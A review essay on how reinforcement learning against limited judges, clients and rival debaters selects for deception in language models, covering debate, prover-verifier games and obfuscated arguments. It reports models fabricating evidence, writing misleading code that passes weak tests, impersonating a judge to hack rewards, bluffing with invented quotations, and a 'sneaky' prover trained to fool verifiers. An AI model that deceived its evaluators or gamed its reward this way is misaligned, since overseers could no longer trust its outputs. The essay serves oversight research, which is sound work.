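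The training changed how the models were wrong. The untrained model also invented evidence, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently, and its invented statistics were more convincing. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet only the untrained model's program failed the student's tests.

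Wen and colleagues also trained some models to be correct rather than to win approval. These models improved at the task, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. El and Zou's experiment lacks this comparison. Both kinds of model went through reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and the main difference was whether the reward depended on the truth or on a judge with limited ability to find it. The result is good evidence that such a judge can select for misleading outputs even when agents don't compete.

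A misleading answer that earns approval counts as a deceptive signal in the functional sense, but the models may not have been lying. Wen and colleagues tested a detector, based on a model's internal activity, that had identified deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly. It did little better than guessing on the programs from their own model. That model may have learned which kinds of program get accepted, without representing any of them as wrong.

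### Persuading a juror

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of El and Zou's experiment. The closest successor, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), has no rival persuader. It trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

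After 100 training steps, a prosecutor facing a juror who started at 10% raised the juror's probability by 86 points, up from 37 or 49 points before training, depending on the size of the model. The number of fabricated claims per case rose from about one to more than six. These changes are much larger than those El and Zou found, perhaps because reinforcement learning over many steps applies more pressure than one round of fine-tuning on winners. The models also fabricated more in two settings they hadn't trained on, the house sale and nutrition advice tasks of Abdulhai and colleagues.

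A more sceptical juror led the trained prosecutor to use false information more often. When the juror started out undecided, 73% of the prosecutor's cases contained false information, and when the juror started out doubtful, nearly all did. A sceptical audience demands more evidence, and a sender that lacks real evidence can make some up, so scepticism protects the audience only if it leads them to check what they are told.

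Wei and colleagues also examined which tactics were associated with the largest changes in belief, after allowing for differences between cases and between prompts. False information and misrepresentation ranked near the top, but so did honest tactics such as logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, and the models adopted whichever ones worked.

The prosecutors also became worse at recognising their own fabrications. When researchers showed them fabricated claims and asked whether the evidence supported them, later versions were more likely to say yes, even to the same claims. Part of the increase in fabricated claims therefore came from models that could no longer tell what the evidence supported. In the Bidding Arena, by contrast, models without guidance identified all of their own deceptive statements when asked afterwards, so a lie detector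 could help only with the bidders, even though both groups made false claims.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues likewise found that honesty fell when a single seller trained against a single buyer. Training can therefore select for false claims without rivalry between senders. Rivalry could still make false claims more common, but the existing experiments can't show whether it does. Even El and Zou's models had no real rival in training, because both messages came from the same model and described the same product. The audience in effect picked the better of two drafts, much as users do when they compare responses for ordinary RLHF.

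### What rivalry could add

A simple calculation suggests how rivalry and checking interact. Suppose two equally good bidders compete for a contract, and a false promise beats an honest one unless the client catches it, which happens with probability *q*. The client rejects any bidder it catches and chooses at random between equal promises. The table gives the first bidder's chance of winning.

| First bidder | Rival is honest | Rival lies |
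|---|---|---|
| Honest | ½ | *q* |
| Lies | 1 − *q* | (1 − *q*²)/2 |

If the client can't check anything, *q* is 0. A liar then always beats an honest rival, so lying is evolutionarily stable. Ying and colleagues' claim may therefore be right for a market like theirs, although the support comes from this argument, not their data. When everyone lies, each bidder still wins half the contracts, as it would if everyone were honest, so only the client is worse off.

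If the client catches 60% of false promises (*q* = 0.6), a liar wins 40% of the time against an honest rival, and honesty is stable. Lying is stable when *q* is below about 0.41, and honesty is stable when *q* is 0.5 or above. Between those values, a population would contain both liars and honest competitors.

If there is only one bidder, and the client hires it whenever its promise is good enough, a bidder that can deliver on time has no reason to lie, even if nobody checks. A bidder that can't deliver would lose the contract by admitting it, so it gains by lying at any *q* below 1, unless being caught brings a penalty beyond losing the contract. Competition therefore gives capable bidders a reason to lie as well, because being good enough no longer wins the contract. Whether lying then benefits them depends on how often the client can catch it.

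A trained sender can learn which claims a client checks, and the calculation doesn't account for this. In Wen and colleagues' study, the programs passed the testers' simple cases because training had rewarded passing them. A client who often checks a few predictable facts may catch fewer lies than one who rarely checks but chooses unpredictable facts.

There is little direct evidence about audiences that can check what they are told. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent serves a company whose interests may conflict with the customer's. The customer can verify what the agent says, and is more likely to do so when it trusts the agent less. To test whether checking removes the reward for false claims, researchers could train some agents with customers that check often and others with customers that rarely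 check.

At the other extreme, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) used GPT-5.1 agents as both buyers and sellers in a market for services whose quality buyers can't judge, as with many car repairs. When the agents met repeatedly, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers chose mostly by price. Price competition was fierce, but it did not make the sellers honest. The models weren't trained in the market, though, so the fraud shows only what behavior such a market elicits.

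### An experiment to separate the two

El and Zou's sales task could be adapted to tell the effects of rivalry from those of an audience that can't check. Researchers would train copies of one model in four groups:

| | Audience sees only the pitch | Audience also sees the true description |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch shown alone | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Pitch shown beside another seller's | Group 3 | Group 4 |

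In every group, the model would write two drafts per product, and the researchers would fine-tune it on one of them. Groups 1 and 2 would keep the draft that more customers said they would buy from when they saw it by itself. Groups 3 and 4 would keep the draft that more often beat a competing product's pitch, written by another model that was also learning. Each group would discard half of its drafts, so stricter selection in one group couldn't explain a difference between them. A fifth group would keep a draft at random, to show what fine-tuning does without any audience.

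Afterwards, all the models would write pitches for the same new products, and a judge with access to the true descriptions would count the false claims. To detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% reliably, researchers would need about 7,700 pitches from each model, compared with 1,024 in El and Zou's test. They would also need to repeat the training several times, since two runs of the same procedure can produce different models.

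If false claims increased about equally in groups 1 and 3 and nowhere else, the audience's inability to check would be responsible, and rivalry would add little. If they increased only in group 3, the increase would require both. An increase in group 4 would be the most worrying result, because it would mean that competing sellers learn to deceive even customers who have the facts. Wen and colleagues' results make some increase in group 1 likely. The calculation above predicts a larger one in group 3, especially for good products, whose sellers would have little reason to lie without competitors.

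## Contests in which a rival can expose a falsehood

A client that can't check a bid could ask a competing firm to review it. That firm knows the trade and wants the contract, so it has the knowledge and the motive to point out a false promise. In signalling terms, an informed rival with opposed interests can check the sender's claims for the receiver. The bidders in the Bidding Arena could not do this because each one's profile was private.

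Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems in contests of this kind. Two copies of a model see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training by self-play strengthens whatever wins. After training, the developer can use the model's first answer without running a debate.

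The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose two debaters have read a story that the judge can't see, and they debate whether a ship's engineer knew about a cracked fuel tank before take-off. The first debater says she didn't, and points out how surprised she looks when the alarm sounds. The second quotes a sentence in which she runs her thumb along the crack and signs the launch form. A search of the text confirms that the sentence is there. To defend its answer, the first debater has to claim that the engineer was dreaming or that it was a different ship, and the second can answer each new claim with another quotation. A single adviser arguing that she didn't know would have left the sentence out.

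A rival can also save the judge a lot of work. There are 78,498 prime numbers below one million. If a debater claims there are 78,500, it must say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Its rival picks a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle a far larger class of problems than a judge could by checking a single answer.

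"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole digit and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to a judge. When the judge saw six random pixels instead, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It was counted as winning only if it beat all nine possible lies. If the liar didn't have to commit to one digit at the start, the honest program won 74.4% of the time. The programs searched for good moves instead of learning them, and neither could lie about a pixel.

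### Do judges become more accurate?

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with language models, using questions about science-fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and a mark showing which quotations were genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for one of the two answers and the judge could question it.

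| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. The added persuasiveness made the judge more accurate when the models debated, but less accurate when they acted as advisers.

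A single adviser is easy to outperform, however, because it had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed it would score 50%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) repeated the comparison on nine tasks, and debate did better than a single adviser on all of them. But debate clearly beat a judge working alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Even then, most judges would have done better by reading the text themselves. On problems in maths, logic and general knowledge, debate helped little or not at all.

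When the adviser could pick its own side, it chose the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, so a judge that trusted it would usually have been right. But the judge found the adviser just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so using the judge's verdicts as a reward would reinforce the adviser's mistakes. With a rival present, the judge caught many more of these mistakes, though it also rejected more correct answers.

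Those models are now old, but results from 2026 are also mixed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had one model solve coding and logic problems, a copy of it agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge. The critic improved the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings, but didn't improve it in the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge mostly stopped approving wrong solutions. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. Because these problems occurred together, the study doesn't show which one matters more.

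Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people on obscure scientific topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These figures don't fully support the title. The group that read debates started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and the percentages are consistent with a group of only 92 people, which would be too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

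### Training models to win debates

None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they can't show what competition would select for. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate the same kind of story questions. The model debated copies of itself, and training favoured the speeches that made the judge more confident in its side. They also trained a separate copy in the same way to act as a single adviser.

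Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but no more accurate as the advisers did. The debater quoted 96% more words from the story after training. The adviser seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debater's methods worked about as well on a judge it hadn't trained with, while the adviser's worked less reliably, which suggests that the adviser had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

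Refutation seems to have added little to judges' accuracy. Judges were right 68% of the time with a single adviser, 75% when they read speeches by two advisers who never saw each other's arguments, and 77% with a debate, so most of the gain came from hearing both sides. One-round debates, in which neither side could reply, worked as well as two-round debates.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a much stronger model on harder problems. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdict supplies the reward, and reward hacking means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. A Gemini model played both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker Gemini model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward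 of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the comparison runs, Alice worked without a critic.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert text made to look as if it came from the judge or Bob, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained it. With Bob, this behaviour did not develop and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from an answer key.

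The critic may not be the only reason Alice stayed honest. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems, so she may have had less time to learn how to fool the judge. Slower training less obviously explains her higher peak. It also can't easily explain why, when the researchers weakened the judge, it stayed more reliable if Alice could reply to Bob than if she couldn't.

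### Do debaters become more honest?

Debate training can make the judge more accurate without making the debaters more honest. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, one debater always had to defend the wrong answer, so training rewarded the model for arguing well for falsehoods as often as for truths. The judge became more accurate because training helped the truthful side more, but the model did not learn to prefer the truth. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid this by letting debaters choose their own answers, even if both chose the same one.

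Alice did choose her own answers, and having a rival seems to have made her more honest, since she stopped impersonating the judge. Bob became less honest. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. This happened whether his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the strongest case against Alice. Because his behaviour changed during training and went against an instruction to be fair, this is evidence that training selected for the behaviour rather than that the prompt elicited it.

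With the standard judge, Bob mostly pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, or quibbled over the wording of the problem. With the weakened judge, he mainly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge often believed him. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues don't report how often he did this before and after training, so the size of the change is unknown.

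Bob's reward explains why he bluffed. When Alice is right, he gets almost nothing for admitting it, but he gets something for inventing an error if even one vote in eight goes his way. Unlike a poker player, he risks nothing by bluffing. Irving and colleagues suggested that judges punish misleading statements that the other side exposes. But Bob, like a bidder that can't deliver on time, loses if he tells the truth, so only a penalty worse than losing would deter him.

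Such a penalty also requires the judge to recognise a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with human debaters, dropped the rule that a debater caught in a lie automatically loses. Honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and the judge couldn't always tell whether someone had lied.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also tried rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant supporting Alice or refuting her. This required the correct answers, which a developer wouldn't have for the tasks where debate is most needed. Even with this reward, Bob improved only slowly. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, so his difficulty was persuading the judge.

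### Judges swayed by style

When the critic had no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticism and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limiting criticism to 150 words stopped this, but it also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that a debater will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. They mention a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic also learned to win with spurious objections.

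When Alice could reply, her accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched her accuracy with the standard judge and no reply, although she too began using capital letters and accusing Bob. Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no difference. Their critic had not been trained in debate and so had not learned to bluff, which may have left little for a reply to correct.

People may also be easy to sway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in conversations with a single AI adviser, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. This is a reason to give people a second, opposing source, but people who can't tell whether one adviser's argument is true may still be unable to tell after hearing an opposing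 one.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%, but none of the methods tested for combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy. When similar AI judges discussed a case, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority, while the opposite happened in more diverse panels.

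### Training the checker

Another approach is to train the judge along with the models it judges. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. The helpful role rewarded correct and convincing solutions, and the "sneaky" role rewarded wrong and convincing ones. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In each new round, the verifier also trained on solutions from earlier provers, including tricks that had fooled earlier verifiers.

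The reward that worked best compared a solution's verifier score with the average for that problem and role. If a solution scored 2 points above average, the prover received +2 when the solution's correctness matched the prover's role and −2 when it didn't. Any solution that scored below average received −1. The sneaky prover therefore had to make its errors persuasive, while the helpful prover had to make correct solutions easy for a weaker model to recognise.

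Kirchner and colleagues then gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. A prover trained only to get the right answer had become very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them more slowly and made more mistakes. After training against the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax".

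Later verifiers were also harder to fool. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler, and in a pilot study with design flaws, people caught fewer of them in later rounds. The contest thus made honest answers easier to check and, by design, trained a better deceiver. The same network played both the helpful and sneaky roles, so a developer who released the prover would have to make sure it stayed in the helpful one.

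In this game, the rival helps only by giving the verifier deceptive examples to learn from, and it never comments on the other side's answer. Someone has to label those examples correctly. Debate doesn't require these labels, which makes it more attractive for questions whose answers nobody knows.

The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

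### Flaws that are too costly to find

The prime-counting debate worked because the honest debater could tell which half of the range contained the error. Sometimes neither debater can locate the error. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to find out which, and that could take longer than any debater has. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that has no factor, and Alice will win.

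In the obfuscated arguments problem, the liar doesn't need to know where the flaw in its argument is. The flaw only needs to be as hard for the rival to find as it is for the liar. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

In their solution, Alice still breaks her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a human can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she is wrong, and the amount depends on the size of the error.

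Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Bob can also say that the ten claims are almost certainly not all true, so Alice's original claim earns her nothing either. An honest Alice who knows the answers does better, because if Bob gives a true claim only a 50% chance, she can say that his estimate is too low and gain 0.5.

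Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average unearned gain to almost nothing, using computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. For example, if 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, 100 of those findings would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. An argument with ten steps that must all be correct is fragile, because a 5% doubt about each step could mean a 50% chance that the argument fails. The method would therefore reject some correct arguments, but it would not let false ones through.

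Bob may need far more computation than the word "comparable" suggests. The limit they prove on his computation contains the factor 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of claims at each step. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to break her argument into very few pieces at a time. The July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The theorem describes debaters that play almost perfectly, which training may not produce.

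### Why debaters might not expose each other

In a single debate with opposed rewards, two debaters have no reason to leave each other's falsehoods alone. If both tell the same lie and the judge can't choose between them, each wins half the time. A debater that tells the truth and exposes the other's lie can win every time.

Changing the reward can remove a debater's incentive to expose its rival. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent lie. If each receives 1 whenever the judge sees no dishonesty, a debater that exposes its rival can't receive more than 1 and may receive less. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that debates in which a draw was possible did no better than training without a critic, though they don't say whether the debaters refrained from exposing each other.

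Debaters could also forget how to expose lies. Irving and colleagues worried that once both agents had become honest, they would have no lies to practise on, so an agent that started lying again would win for a while. Training against a mixture of earlier opponents might prevent this. In the Gemini experiment, the researchers matched each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob and found no clear sign of such cycles. Fixed critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic.
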